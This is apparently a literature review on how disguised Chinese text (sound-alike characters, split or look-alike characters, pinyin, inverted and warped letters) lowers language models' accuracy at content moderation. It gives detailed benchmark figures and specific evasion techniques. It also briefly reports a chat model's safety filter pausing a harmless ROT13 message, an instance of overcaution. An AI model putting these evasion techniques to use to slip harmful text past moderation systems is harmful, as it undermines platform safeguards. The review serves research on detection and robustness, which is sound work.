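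Xiao and colleagues also tested the plain sentences, so their results isolate the effect of the disguise. They used macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for offensive and harmless sentences. The score of GPT-4o, then a new model, fell from 0.796 on the plain sentences to 0.638 on the altered ones with a Chinese prompt, and from 0.764 to 0.677 with an English one. The researchers also trained three smaller models to detect offensive Chinese: Mistral-7B (2023), LLaMA-3-8B (2024) and Qwen1.5-MoE (2024). All three also scored lower on the altered sentences, and Mistral-7B fell from 0.691 to 0.547 with the Chinese prompt.

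Adding pinyin to the altered sentences had mixed effects in the paper's own figures, although according to the paper it made every model worse. Across four models and two prompt languages, pinyin raised the score in four of the eight comparisons and lowered it in the other four. Mistral-7B gained the most, from 0.547 to 0.643 with the Chinese prompt, and Qwen1.5-MoE lost the most, from 0.644 to 0.597 with the English one. For GPT-4o, the effect was about 0.01 in either direction.

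The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest, but Guo and colleagues still found a clearer benefit from pinyin for GPT-4o. The choice of measure doesn't explain this, because their GPT-4o score still rises with pinyin when converted to macro F1, from 0.683 to 0.717.

The way the text was altered probably matters more. In the first version of their paper, from June 2024, Xiao and colleagues altered the same sentences with a program that still replaced about 30% of the characters, but chose words from a general homophone dictionary instead of going through the list of offensive terms. With the Chinese prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.727 on these sentences, and pinyin raised this to 0.741. In the final version, with the same prompt, pinyin lowered the score from 0.638 to 0.630. A transcription may be most useful when the rest of the sentence is easy to read. In the RedNote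 comments that Guo and colleagues quote, usually only one or two words are disguised, and the rest provide context. When a third of the characters are wrong, the model has to work out several words at once from syllables that each have many possible readings.

Guo and colleagues also used a later version of GPT-4o and defined what counts as offensive, while Xiao and colleagues simply asked whether the text was offensive. Adding pinyin may make models perform worse on ordinary text. When Xiao and colleagues added it to the plain sentences, GPT-4o's score with the Chinese prompt fell from 0.796 to 0.763. A platform might therefore do better to add pinyin only to posts that already look suspicious.

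### Do models decode the sound or remember the slang?

All of these scores combine decoding with judgement, but Ma and colleagues tested decoding alone. They collected 365 popular sound-alikes from posts written between 2010 and 2025 on Weibo and Tieba, two large Chinese platforms, and asked four models for the original words. Without context, DeepSeek-R1 restored 83% and o3-mini 62%. Both are reasoning models from early 2025. Two small models from 2024 did much worse, with Qwen2.5-7B restoring 22% and Llama 3.1 8B restoring 5%.

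A model can get many of these substitutions right from memory, because people have been writing 鸭梨 for "pressure" for years. Ma and colleagues therefore made new versions that keep the sound but that hardly anyone would write, such as 鸦黎, which is also *yālí*. A model that worked purely from sound would do equally well on both. When every character was replaced with one of these new versions, the share that DeepSeek-R1 restored fell from 83% to just over half, and o3-mini's fell from 62% to 34%. When the tones changed as well, as in 讶利 (*yàlì*), DeepSeek-R1 restored only 37%. Both models evidently rely partly on memory, though they can also decode some forms they are unlikely to have seen. People might also find 鸦黎 difficult out of context. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* also concludes, from earlier benchmarks, that models often depend on memorised patterns.

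All four models restored meaningless sound-alikes, such as 蕉绿, more often than ones that are also real words, such as 鸭梨. This fits the example of the building in the wind, where a sensible surface meaning seems to have interfered. The larger models had the most trouble with contractions like 酱紫, and the two small models restored none.

Context usually helped. When Ma and colleagues put each word into a sentence, DeepSeek-R1 restored 40 words it had previously got wrong but failed on 17 it had got right. Adding pinyin as well did not change the scores of DeepSeek-R1 or o3-mini, and slightly lowered those of the small models. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini can write out the pinyin themselves while they reason. GPT-4o could not do this when Guo and colleagues asked it for a single digit, which may be why a transcription helped it more.

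Worked examples of decoding helped more than a general instruction to reason step by step. Given sentences as context, Qwen2.5-7B restored 29% of the words. The general instruction lowered this to 28%, but examples that went through the pinyin and the human reasoning raised it to 40%. The same examples raised o3-mini's rate from 72% to 76%.

Guo and Xiao and their colleagues tested moderation with models from 2023 to early 2025, and current models are probably better at decoding. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 2026, makes few mistakes about which characters sound alike unless they differ only in tone. But Ji and colleagues also found that familiarity affects these judgements. When asked for a character's homophone, Qwen2.5 models were more likely to choose a wrong answer if it formed a more common string with that character than the right answer did. The newer Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models showed the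 same tendency. This could be a particular problem in moderation, where the disguised version is often a familiar word and the original is a rarer insult.

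## How do split characters and look-alike symbols affect moderation?

Character decomposition splits 加 (*jiā*, "add") into 力口, which is wider but keeps the same shapes in the same order. Cross-script substitution then replaces 力 and 口 with the Japanese katakana letters カ (*ka*) and ロ (*ro*). A reader may not notice the difference, but software receives different characters. Unicode (2025), the standard that gives each character a number, lists the two katakana letters as 30AB and 30ED, whereas 力 and 口 are 529B and 53E3.

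Split characters are easiest to read when their parts originally stood side by side. 想 (*xiǎng*, "want") has 相 above 心, so a reader who sees 相心 has to stack the parts mentally. Some parts can be split again, as when 湖 (*hú*, "lake") becomes 氵胡 and then 氵古月, but people can also find it hard to identify a phrase split that finely. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* notes that very simple characters have no parts to separate, so writers may use a whole character that looks similar, such as 此 for 比.

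Chinese spammers were using such variants by 2019. In the data behind *Detect Camouflaged Spam Content via StoneSkipping* (2019), a character had on average 297 variants that resembled it in sound or shape. A two-character word would therefore have about 88,000 possible spellings (297 × 297), too many to list by hand. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) includes swaps between Chinese characters and katakana in its tests for moderation software. Zaghouani, Aldous and Gao (2026), in *Beyond English and Evasion*, list decomposition among the evasion tactics of Chinese online communities, but they don't count it separately, so how common it is remains unclear.

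A platform that flags text mixing scripts can still miss substitutes for Chinese characters. Standard mixed-script checks allow Chinese characters alongside katakana because ordinary Japanese combines them. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026), a study of hidden marks in text, found that many substitutes for Chinese characters pass such a check.

### Comparing each post with its altered versions

SinoGlyphBench, which Wang and colleagues published in September 2026, is the most detailed test of these two disguises. In each of its 980 posts, annotators marked one to three short phrases, called anchors, that decide the label. In 哪来的傻杯 ("Where did this stupid jerk come from?"), the anchor is 傻杯, "stupid jerk". Harmless posts also have anchors. In "Don't lump me in with that; I don't dislike people from the Northeast", the anchor is the second half.

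A program then altered the anchors, the background (everything else) or both, once by splitting characters and once by substituting look-alikes. Splitting characters throughout the first example gives 口那来的傻木不. 傻 stays whole because the program changes only characters in a catalogue that the researchers checked by eye.

Comparing the background with the anchors isn't fair if the program can change more characters in the background. Wang and colleagues therefore also selected a subset of 157 posts in which both regions have the same number of changeable characters.

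The researchers tested 12 models on text and also gave the ten that accept images the posts as clean pictures, with black letters on a white background. They compared each model's verdict on an altered post with its verdict on the original, keeping the prompt and format the same. This produced 176,916 pairs, but each post appears in about 180 of them on average, so there are far fewer distinct posts than pairs.

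Some of the originals are already disguised. 傻杯 is a sound-alike for a coarser insult, and some of the posts come from the homophone collection of Guo and colleagues. For those posts, the test measures the further harm done by adding a visual disguise.

Wang and colleagues use four matched measures:

ΔAcc = accuracy on originals − accuracy on altered posts

ΔFNR = false-negative rate on altered posts − false-negative rate on originals

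ΔFPR = false-positive rate on altered posts − false-positive rate on originals

CondAcc = pairs with both verdicts correct ÷ pairs with a correct verdict on the original

A positive value for any of the first three means the disguise made moderation worse. CondAcc (conditioned accuracy) is the share of originally correct verdicts that stay correct after the text is disguised. A verdict is correct only if the model picks the right one of four labels: hostile (an attack on a social group), abusive (other attacks), benign or context-dependent (too vague to judge). If a model labels a hostile post correctly but labels the disguised version abusive, its CondAcc falls, even though it still classifies the post as harmful. An unusable answer to a harmful post counts as a false negative.

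### Losing a quarter of correct verdicts but only five points of accuracy

The disguises raised the false-negative rate by 6.1 percentage points and the false-positive rate by 4.7 points, and lowered accuracy by 5.0 points. When the researchers recalculated the increase in false negatives on random resamples of the posts, 95% of the results fell between 4.9 and 7.3 points, so a few unusual posts can't explain the effect.

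Only 75.7% of the originally correct verdicts survived. This means that models lost 24.3% of their correct verdicts, which seems hard to square with a fall of 5.0 points in accuracy. The explanation is that some wrong verdicts became correct. The results for the four labels imply that models were correct on about 50.3% of the originals and 45.3% of the altered posts. For every 100 pairs, the calculation is then:

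- Correct on the original: 50.3
- Still correct after alteration: 50.3 × 0.757 = 38.1
- Lost: 50.3 − 38.1 = 12.2
- Newly correct: 45.3 − 38.1 = 7.2
- Net fall: 12.2 − 7.2 = 5.0

The lost verdicts make up 24.3% of the 50.3 that were originally correct. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) shows the same gap between changed answers and lost accuracy in public health. One kind of prompt change altered about 19.5% of the answers from both Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano, but accuracy fell by 6 points for Qwen and 8 for GPT.

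Some of the newly correct verdicts are probably luck, but the results for the vague posts suggest another cause. Models correctly labeled only 5.9% of these posts as context-dependent in their original form and 10.1% after alteration. Disguising any post makes it less clear, and a model that answers "context-dependent" more often for that reason will be right about more of the vague posts without understanding them any better.

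Disguising the text also reduced accuracy on benign posts, from 89.4% to 78.3%, the largest fall for any label. About half of that fall came from false positives, which rose by 5.6 points. Nearly all the rest must have come from models calling benign posts unclear, since unusable answers were very rare. At most 10.6% of the original benign posts can have been false positives, so the disguises increased false positives by at least half.

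### Context helps

Altering the whole post harmed moderation the most, raising the false-negative rate by 12.5 percentage points. Only 68.3% of correct verdicts stayed correct, compared with 77.3% when the program altered only the anchors and 81.6% when it altered only the background.

Each of the three alterations accounts for a third of the pairs, so the overall rise of 6.1 points is the average of the three. Altering the whole post added 12.5 points, about twice as much as the two partial alterations combined, which added about 5.8 (3 × 6.1 − 12.5). This is probably because a readable background helps a model restore a disguised insult, and if the insult itself is readable, the model may not need the background.

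False positives followed a different pattern, rising by 5.1 points when the program altered only the anchors, 4.8 when it altered only the background and, by the same calculation, a little over 4 when it altered both. If models simply treated strange characters as a sign of harm, the fully altered posts should have caused the most false positives. But models may also have labeled more of those posts unclear, which would lower the number.

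Altering the anchors lowered accuracy by 2.0 points more than altering the background. This difference doesn't seem to depend on how many characters changed, since it was still 1.8 points after the researchers adjusted for the share of characters altered.

### Text and images

Look-alikes were harder for models than split characters in text, but easier in images. On the balanced subset, with a prompt that didn't warn of deliberate disguises, models kept 83.6% of their correct verdicts on text after characters were split and 76.2% after look-alikes were substituted. With images, the figures were 78.1% and 80.7%. The image figures exclude two of the 12 models, which can't take images, but that doesn't explain the reversal, because the other ten averaged 82.7% and 76.1% on text.

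When 加 is split into 力口, a text model receives two Chinese characters, and its training text may have described 加 as 力 plus 口. The look-alike カロ consists of Japanese letters that normally stand for the sounds *ka* and *ro*, so the model has much less basis for connecting it with 加. Images remove the main difficulty with look-alikes because the two versions look nearly the same. But with either disguise, the model then has to recognize the shapes, and it can mistake a rare component for a common one, as GPT-5.5 did when it copied 佥 as 金.

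The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts that stayed correct when the program altered the whole post, again on the balanced subset and without a warning.

| Model | Text, split | Text, look-alikes | Image, split | Image, look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 98.1 | 91.5 | 95.3 | 94.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.2 | 85.4 | 93.1 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 88.2 | 76.9 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
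| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.6 | 66.7 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83.5 | 63.3 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.0 | 66.7 | 71.2 | 76.1 |
| Intern-S2 Preview | 82.0 | 66.3 | 67.7 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.2 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 68.1 | 68.8 | 69.8 | 76.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.6 | 60.6 | 50.5 | 59.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.3 | 62.8 | 55.9 | 72.8 |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 51.9 | 43.3 | 57.6 | 52.5 |

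In text, look-alikes were harder than split characters for 11 of the 12 models, though the difference was tiny for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In images, split characters were harder for only six of ten models. The average difference in images was 2.5 points across the three alterations, or two or three posts per model. Look-alikes are fairly clearly no longer harder than split characters in images, but it is less clear that they become easier.

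Results vary far more between models than between the two disguises. Gemini 3.1 Pro was correct on 67.2% of the original texts and 66.9% of the fully split ones, so splitting hardly affected it. Most of its errors must have another cause, such as disagreement with the annotators about what counts as hostile. Intern-S1-Pro lost almost half of its correct verdicts. Intern-S2 Preview did much better with 35 billion parameters than Intern-S1-Pro did with about a trillion, so size doesn't explain the loss.

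This test also used pictures of disguised text that were as easy to read as possible. Models did much worse in *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025), which fused parts of Chinese characters together. They recognised even the easiest idioms only 2.5% to 8% of the time, and never recognised many of the others.

People had little trouble with either type of alteration and restored 99.13% of the altered characters. When two annotators compared 200 pairs of altered forms, the combined result favoured the look-alike form in 148 cases and the split form in 20, with no clear preference in the rest. But in the restoration test, the annotators saw one altered character at a time. Someone reading 口那来 in a sentence also has to work out that the first two characters belong together as 哪 and the third stands alone. The annotators didn't moderate whole altered posts either, so it is unclear how many verdicts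 people would have changed.

### Does it help to warn the model?

Wang and colleagues also tried telling the models in the prompt that the text might be deliberately disguised, listing common disguises and adding that a disguise isn't itself a violation. On average, this had little effect. For each combination of disguise and format, it added 1.0 to 1.5 points to the share of correct verdicts that stayed correct when the text was disguised.

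The warning helped more with fully altered text, where the share rose from 77.8% to 81.2% for split characters and from 66.7% to 70.8% for look-alikes. Some models gained much more. Intern-S1-Pro's share rose from 51.9% to 75.8% on fully split text, and GPT-5.4 mini's rose from 48.0% to 64.6% on look-alikes. But when the program split only the anchors, the warning lowered GPT-5.5's share from 93.8% to 82.9%.

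The standard prompt already served part of the warning's purpose. It included a note that the text might be noisy or mix scripts, and it required the model to copy the text and write out the intended message before choosing a label. The warning might help more when added to a typical moderation prompt that asks only for a verdict, but Wang and colleagues didn't test that.

In tests on the two Intern models, adding examples to the warning, such as 沐 written as ミホ, didn't help further. On fully split text, the average share was 67.0% with the standard prompt, 78.0% with the warning and 72.4% with the warning and examples. The drop from 78.0% to 72.4% is about ten verdicts, too few to show that the examples did harm.

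Changing the font had large effects on the same two models, but in no consistent direction. With the warning, switching from a plain font to a serif one lowered the share for fully altered look-alikes from 76.5% to 63.3%. With the examples, the same switch raised the share for split characters from 60.9% to 68.7%. The differences may reflect unstable verdicts more than how easy each font is to read.

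### Where the errors occur

Under Wang and colleagues' main thresholds for an acceptable copy and restoration, 24.8% of answers failed at reading, 12.0% at recovery and 32.8% at judgment, while 30.4% passed all three steps. Almost none were unusable. With looser thresholds, the failure rates were 16.7% for reading, 9.6% for recovery and 38.9% for judgment. With stricter ones, they were 33.8%, 14.6% and 26.5%. Judgment was therefore the most common point of failure except under the stricter thresholds, where it was reading.

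Models labelled 45.3% of altered posts correctly, but only 30.4% of answers passed all three steps. In the other 14.9% of answers, the label was correct but the copy or the restored message was not close enough to pass. Sometimes the model may have restored only the words that mattered, or written 加 where it was supposed to copy 力口, which counts as a reading error even though the model understood the character.

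Passing the first two steps, reading and recovery, made surprisingly little difference to whether models chose the right label. They did so in 48% of the answers that passed both steps and 40% of those that failed at least one. Even on the original posts, they were right only about half the time. Most of the judgment errors are therefore probably disagreements about the label that would have occurred without any disguise. The researchers don't give the same breakdown for the original posts, which would be needed to test this.

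### How much would have changed anyway?

Language models don't always give the same answer twice, so some verdicts would have changed even if the posts hadn't. Wang and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero wherever a model allowed it. This reduces the variation but doesn't eliminate it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of models that evaluate answers, GPT-4o-mini still changed 2.8% of its verdicts at temperature zero, and GPT-4.1-mini changed 7.9%. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found less variation in whether Llama 3.1 8B refused requests. At temperature zero, a single run agreed with the combined result of five runs 98.7% of the time.

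A rerun control would give each model the original posts twice and count the verdicts that changed. Wang and colleagues don't report one, but they seem to have the data, because their percentages imply that the models judged the original posts separately for each disguise. With the warning prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro's figures fit only if it judged 101 of the 157 original posts correctly in one run and 105 in the other. At least four verdicts must therefore have changed even though the text was the same.

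Without a rerun control, one can still estimate the most that chance could explain. If a test is repeated, chance should make about as many correct verdicts wrong as it makes wrong verdicts correct. If all 7.2 newly correct verdicts per 100 pairs were due to chance, then chance would also explain about 7.2 of the 12.2 lost ones. The disguises would account for the other 5.0, which means they overturned about 10% of correct verdicts rather than 24%. The true figure is probably somewhere in between. Chance matters much less for the rises in false negatives and false positives, because random changes in opposite directions mostly cancel out.

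Borderline posts probably account for many of the changes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models the same moral dilemmas repeatedly and then in altered form. Dilemmas that got inconsistent verdicts from a model across identical runs were also more likely to get a different verdict when altered, although the link was only weak to moderate.

SinoGlyphBench probably contains many borderline posts, since the annotators' initial agreement on the labels was only 0.333. If each annotator used the four labels about as often as they appear in the final data, two annotators chose the same label for a little over half of the posts. An accuracy of 50% on the original posts is close to that rate, so it doesn't mean that the models are poor moderators. The annotators agreed much more on which words mattered. On 100 posts that they checked in more detail, the overlap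 between their anchors had an F1 of 0.884, so the comparison between anchors and background is more reliable than the labels.

Unreliable labels also make it harder to measure how much a disguise hurts a model's performance. Suppose a harmless post is mislabeled "abusive". A model that understands the original post will call it benign, which counts as an error. If the disguise then leads the model to call the post abusive, that counts as an improvement. Labeling mistakes like this would make the average damage look smaller than it is.

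At least 19.4% of verdicts changed after the disguise, regardless of which labels are right. This counts the 12.2 correct verdicts lost and 7.2 gained per 100 pairs, and switches from one wrong label to another would add to it. By contrast, in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), gemma4 and qwen3.5 kept 95% to 96% of their decisions on random posts when researchers varied only how detailed the moderation policy was. Fewer changes would be expected there, because the models had two options instead of four and random posts are probably easier to judge. Still, a gap this large suggests that much of the instability in SinoGlyphBench comes from the disguises.

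### Newer models and tests

The models in SinoGlyphBench date from late 2025 to May 2026. They include GPT-5.5, announced on April 23 (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026), and Gemini 3.5 Flash, released on May 19 (Google Cloud, *Gemini 3.5 Flash*). The test came out before newer models such as those in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results suggest that newer models could make split characters a minor problem. But GPT-5.5, which is newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost a third of its correct verdicts on fully altered look-alikes in text, so a later release date does not by itself guarantee better results.

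Two other studies from 2026 don't settle the question. Zaghouani and colleagues had a native speaker write 1,897 Chinese prompts by hand to reflect real evasion tactics, but they leave testing models to later work. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, Maddula (2026) tested five open models in October on requests altered with emojis, invisible characters, number-for-letter spellings and other methods. The tests measured whether the models complied with harmful requests, not how well they moderated posts.

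## What happens when letters are inverted, rotated or deformed?

A writer can make plain text look upside down by choosing existing characters that resemble inverted letters and putting them in reverse order, so "hello" becomes "ollǝɥ". In an image, the writer can rotate or bend the letters themselves. A text model has to know which letter each odd character stands for, whereas a vision model has to recognise ordinary letters at an unusual angle or in an unusual shape.

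### Upside-down plain text

These are the Unicode numbers behind "hello" and its inverted form:

| Letter | Number | Inverted form | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0068 | ɥ | 0265 |
| e | 0065 | ǝ | 01DD |
| l | 006C | l | 006C |
| o | 006F | o | 006F |

When "hello" is turned upside down as "ollǝɥ", the l and the o stay the same because they look much the same either way up. The inverted h and e are characters with ordinary uses of their own. ɥ is the phonetic symbol for the sound at the start of the French word *huit*, and ǝ is a letter in some Nigerian alphabets. The order is reversed because turning a page upside down moves the last letter to the front. Software receives 006F 006C 006C 01DD 0265 instead of 0068 0065 006C 006C 006F, so the word no longer matches its entry in a keyword list.

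Antonov's *UpsideDownTextConvert* describes a program that reverses the text, replaces each character that has an inverted form and leaves the rest unchanged. Elysia Tools' *upside down text* also lets users skip the reversal, which would turn "hello" into "ɥǝllo". Moderation models therefore need to handle inverted letters in either order.

Unicode has very few inverted Chinese characters, so Antonov's rule would reverse the order of most Chinese text but leave the characters upright. Pinyin, however, can be inverted like English. In an example from Lin and colleagues, *ni* (你, "you") becomes !u, with an exclamation mark for the upside-down i. To recover such a message, a model has to restore the letters, reverse their order and then work out the characters from pinyin without tones.

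Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, write the rule for turning a string as a formula. If r(c) is the inverted form of the character c, then

turned(c₁c₂…cₙ) = r(cₙ)…r(c₂)r(c₁).

Applying the rule twice gives back the original, so decoding is the same operation as encoding. But some letters turn into other ordinary letters: n swaps with u, b with q, and d with p. The word "up" becomes "dn", which contains no unusual character to reveal the inversion.

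### Can language models apply the rule?

Wang, Liu and colleagues gave six small models strings of b, q, d, p, 6 and 9, and asked what each would become when rotated 180 degrees. For example, bp6 becomes 9dq. Four models copied all 342 strings correctly, but none of the six rotated more than 3.2% of them correctly.

The researchers also showed nine models the strings as images, and the best score was 6.1%, or 21 strings. Explaining the rule in the prompt didn't help; the best score was then 3.2%. In the published examples, several models turned 6b into b6 instead of the correct q9, reversing the order but leaving the characters upright.

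These results probably exaggerate how hard inverted words are to read. The strings were meaningless, so a model couldn't use its vocabulary to correct a mistake, as it could with ollǝɥ. The models also had to answer with the string alone, so they couldn't write out the steps. The six models in the text test have at most about 9 billion parameters, and much larger models might do better. But the strings contained only ordinary characters, so the test didn't check whether models know what ǝ or ɥ stands for.

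Some indirect evidence suggests that larger models have learned letter-substitution tables well. Sweigart (2026) informally tested several chat models on a short message with every letter shifted 13 places along the alphabet. Even models that don't reason at length could read it. Claude Opus 4.6's safety filters paused the chat, although the message only asked whether the model understood it. Upside-down text also uses a fixed substitution table that appears widely online, but it reverses the order of the characters too. Language models are known to be weak at tasks that depend on character order. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that they often struggle with such fine-grained tasks in Chinese, English and Korean.

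There is little direct evidence on inverted words. Lin and colleagues list "inverted or deformed typography" among the disguises in their Chinese benchmark, but they don't score it separately. SinoGlyphBench, by Wang and colleagues, includes no inverted or deformed text.

*perturber* (Tran, 2026) catalogues 68 text alterations that could be used in a proper test. They include look-alike letters and hidden control characters that make text display in a different order from how it is stored. Tran has not yet published a full comparison of models, but did ask Llama 3.3 70B to rate whether altered texts kept their meaning. The model gave low ratings to the group of changes that includes look-alikes, although Tran says that people recover the same meaning. Llama may have been unable to read some of these texts, in which case its ratings are weak evidence of what people can read.

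### Symbols that models replace with a guess

If a model doesn't recognize which character a symbol resembles, it can answer a different question from the one a person would read. In their study of disguised homework, Alexander and colleagues took a well-known puzzle about measuring out four gallons of water with an 8-gallon jug and two smaller ones, and replaced the 8 with a symbol that looks like a 6. A person would read "6-gallon jug", but Gemini answered the textbook question about an 8-gallon jug.

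In another exercise, students had to find a formula for 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on. When the researchers replaced only the first 1 with a symbol resembling a 7, ChatGPT said that some symbols hadn't displayed properly and solved the original exercise. When they replaced every 1, ChatGPT read the symbol as π and gave a formula containing π. That was still wrong, but closer to the question on the page, because ChatGPT treated the symbol as a number that appeared in every term. A more heavily altered text can therefore be easier to interpret if the same symbol recurs.

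Numbers are particularly hard to recover from context. The inverted letter in "hǝllo" is easy to infer from the other letters, but the rest of a puzzle about a jug doesn't show whether the jug holds six gallons or eight.

Alexander and colleagues tested 69 questions without pictures. On average, it took 1.54 attempts to get a wrong answer from ChatGPT and 1.67 from Gemini, with about three altered characters per attempt. The researchers could revise a question and try again, up to 12 times in one case, so these figures are not error rates. They also reworded some questions, and at least one attempt used no look-alike characters. They don't say which versions of ChatGPT and Gemini they used, and they relied on their own judgement that people could read the symbols.

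### Rotated text in images

A model reading an image doesn't need to have learned the characters ǝ or ɥ, because a rotated e is still an e. But most of the text in its training images was presumably upright. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* can't show how much this matters, even though some models read over 99% of its rotated images correctly, because its strings turn into other ordinary characters when rotated. For example, a rotated image of 6b is the same as an upright image of q9.

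In *Seeing Straight*, Goswami, Ravi and colleagues (2025) tested text that really was sideways or upside down. They divided 347 scanned receipts evenly among four orientations (upright, upside down and on either side) and measured how many of four fields each system extracted correctly. Because a quarter of the receipts stayed upright, the overall scores make the loss from rotation look smaller than it was. The last column of the table estimates the score on the rotated receipts alone, assuming that the systems read the upright quarter as well as they read upright receipts in general.

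| System | All upright (%) | Mixed positions (%) | Turned receipts only, estimated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| docTR (text-recognition program) | 65 | 16 | 0 |
| Tesseract (text-recognition program) | 49 | 24 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 36 | 29 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63 | 47 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 73 | 68 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70 | 70 | 70 |

docTR apparently read nothing on a receipt that wasn't upright, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was hardly affected. A platform that runs a simple text-recognition program and passes the result to a moderation model could therefore miss a message that a good vision model would read without difficulty.

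When the researchers slanted 50 scanned forms by turning them in multiples of 30 degrees, Gemini 2.5 Flash's word error score, where 0 is perfect, rose from 35 to 54, and GPT-4o's rose from 38 to 80. Right-angle turns had affected Gemini 2.5 Flash much less in a test on computer-generated documents, where its score rose only from 22 to 26.

Straightening the forms first brought both models back to about their original scores. Goswami and colleagues trained a small model to recognise the angle, and it was right for 98% of the forms, while GPT-4o was right for only 34%. Straightening works when the whole image has been turned, but if a writer inverts only a few letters, rotating the image to correct them would turn the others upside down.

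Newer models can still make basic errors about direction. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested whether four commercial chat models could tell which way each letter E pointed on eye charts. All of them did well when the letters pointed right, as an E normally does. When every letter pointed up, GPT got 97% right without extended reasoning and Grok got 64%, but Claude and Gemini got none. With reasoning, Grok reached 100%, Claude 35% and Gemini 7%.

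Guessing would have scored about 25%, so a score of zero means Claude and Gemini were consistently wrong. All the letters on that chart pointed the same way, so this may be one mistake repeated many times. Naming a letter's direction is also a different task from reading it. A model can recognise an E at any angle without knowing which way it points, but it needs the direction to tell n from u or 6 from 9.

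Models can struggle with the order of characters even when each one is upright. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Vertically Written Japanese Text* (2025) found that every model tested read horizontal Japanese reasonably well but did much worse when the text ran from top to bottom. Qwen2.5-VL sometimes read across the columns instead of down them. GPT-5 and several others seemed to follow the order to some extent but misread more characters than in horizontal text. Training on vertical text improved the results substantially, which suggests that a lack of such training caused much of the problem.

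### Warped letters

Warping bends letters without turning them. In *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) shifted each point of an image by a small amount, moving neighbouring points in similar directions, so the text looked as if it were printed on stretched rubber. They first tested six models on 100 questions about text in images, using 18 kinds of distortion. Warping lowered accuracy by an average of 31% relative to clean images, while a slight rotation lowered it by 14%. The comparison is reasonably fair because the researchers matched the distortions by how different the images should look to a person, but five of the six models were small open ones.

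Stronger models kept much more of their accuracy in the main test, which used 812 images and five distortions at three strengths each. On documents, receipts and similar images, Gemini 3 Flash kept at least 92% of its accuracy under every distortion, including warping. On charts, tables and geometry diagrams, it kept at least 86%. In its worst cases, the small model Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct kept only 77% on the first set and 63% on the second, though a distortion other than warping may have caused those results. Cheng and colleagues report figures for GPT-5.1 which imply that medium warping alone did not reduce its accuracy on the document set.

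These distortions were mild enough to leave most of the text legible, and they affected the whole image in a similar way. The fused characters in *Visible Yet Unreadable* were harder for models, which rarely recognised them. People could still read them, and the paper suggests this is because readers have strong expectations, which models lack, about how the parts of a character fit together. A model that can read a creased receipt may therefore still fail on a deliberately deformed Chinese character.

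None of these image tests involved content moderation. There are still no separate figures on how often moderation models miss harmful posts or flag harmless ones when Chinese text is inverted or deformed.

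## Which disguises do models miss most, and do they understand those they catch?

Studies of single disguises are hard to compare because their posts, models and prompts differ. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* avoids this problem by altering the same sentences in eight ways. The researchers took 2,533 toxic sentences (insulting, discriminatory or threatening) from ToxiCN, the collection that Xiao and colleagues also used. GPT-4o-mini picked out the toxic words, and annotators judged 98.6% of its selections correct. A program then disguised those words, and each disguise changed about 28% of the characters in a sentence on average.

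Five of the eight disguises are homophones, split characters, full pinyin, pinyin initials and emojis. The sixth uses a similar-looking Chinese character, such as 也 for 池 ("pond"). The seventh uses the traditional form of a character, such as 樂 for 乐 ("happy"), which is standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong but not on the mainland. The eighth shuffles the characters of a word, turning 计算 ("calculate") into 算计 ("scheme").

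Four annotators rated how readable the results were on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded anything below 3. The remaining 20,087 altered sentences make up a test set called CNTP. Nine models then judged whether each sentence was toxic. The table gives the percentage they flagged when the prompt was in Chinese.

| Disguise | Readability (1–5) | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen-turbo | Average of nine models |
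|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81.3 | 83.1 | 90.6 | 86.2 |
| Homophones | 4.2 | 49.0 | 39.0 | 68.1 | 51.3 |
| Pinyin initials | 3.5 | 55.7 | 41.7 | 79.1 | 56.5 |
| Similar-looking characters | 3.7 | 66.5 | 59.6 | 85.9 | 69.3 |
| Split characters | 3.5 | 74.2 | 56.0 | 83.0 | 69.4 |
| Emojis | 3.9 | 73.3 | 59.4 | 90.2 | 73.6 |
| Shuffled characters | 3.8 | 79.5 | 63.8 | 89.9 | 77.5 |
| Full pinyin | 4.4 | 88.6 | 74.5 | 94.0 | 79.4 |
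| Traditional characters | 4.5 | 93.7 | 82.4 | 94.9 | 89.7 |

Homophones were the hardest disguise for eight of the nine models. The exception, Qwen2.5-7B, scored less than half a point lower on pinyin initials. GPT-4o caught 49% of the homophones, close to the 44% it caught when Guo and colleagues tested it on sound-alikes that people had actually posted, so its low score isn't just a result of using program-generated disguises.

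Annotators found homophones much easier to read than split characters, but the models caught far fewer of them. For example, GPT-4o detected nothing toxic in a sentence calling someone a 韩箭 (*hánjiàn*, "Korean arrow"), which sounds like 汉奸 (*hànjiān*, "traitor"). Pinyin initials were hard for both people and models, probably because they leave out so much. "SR" could stand for 生日 (*shēngrì*, "birthday") or 杀人 (*shārén*, "to kill someone"), and only the context shows which is meant.

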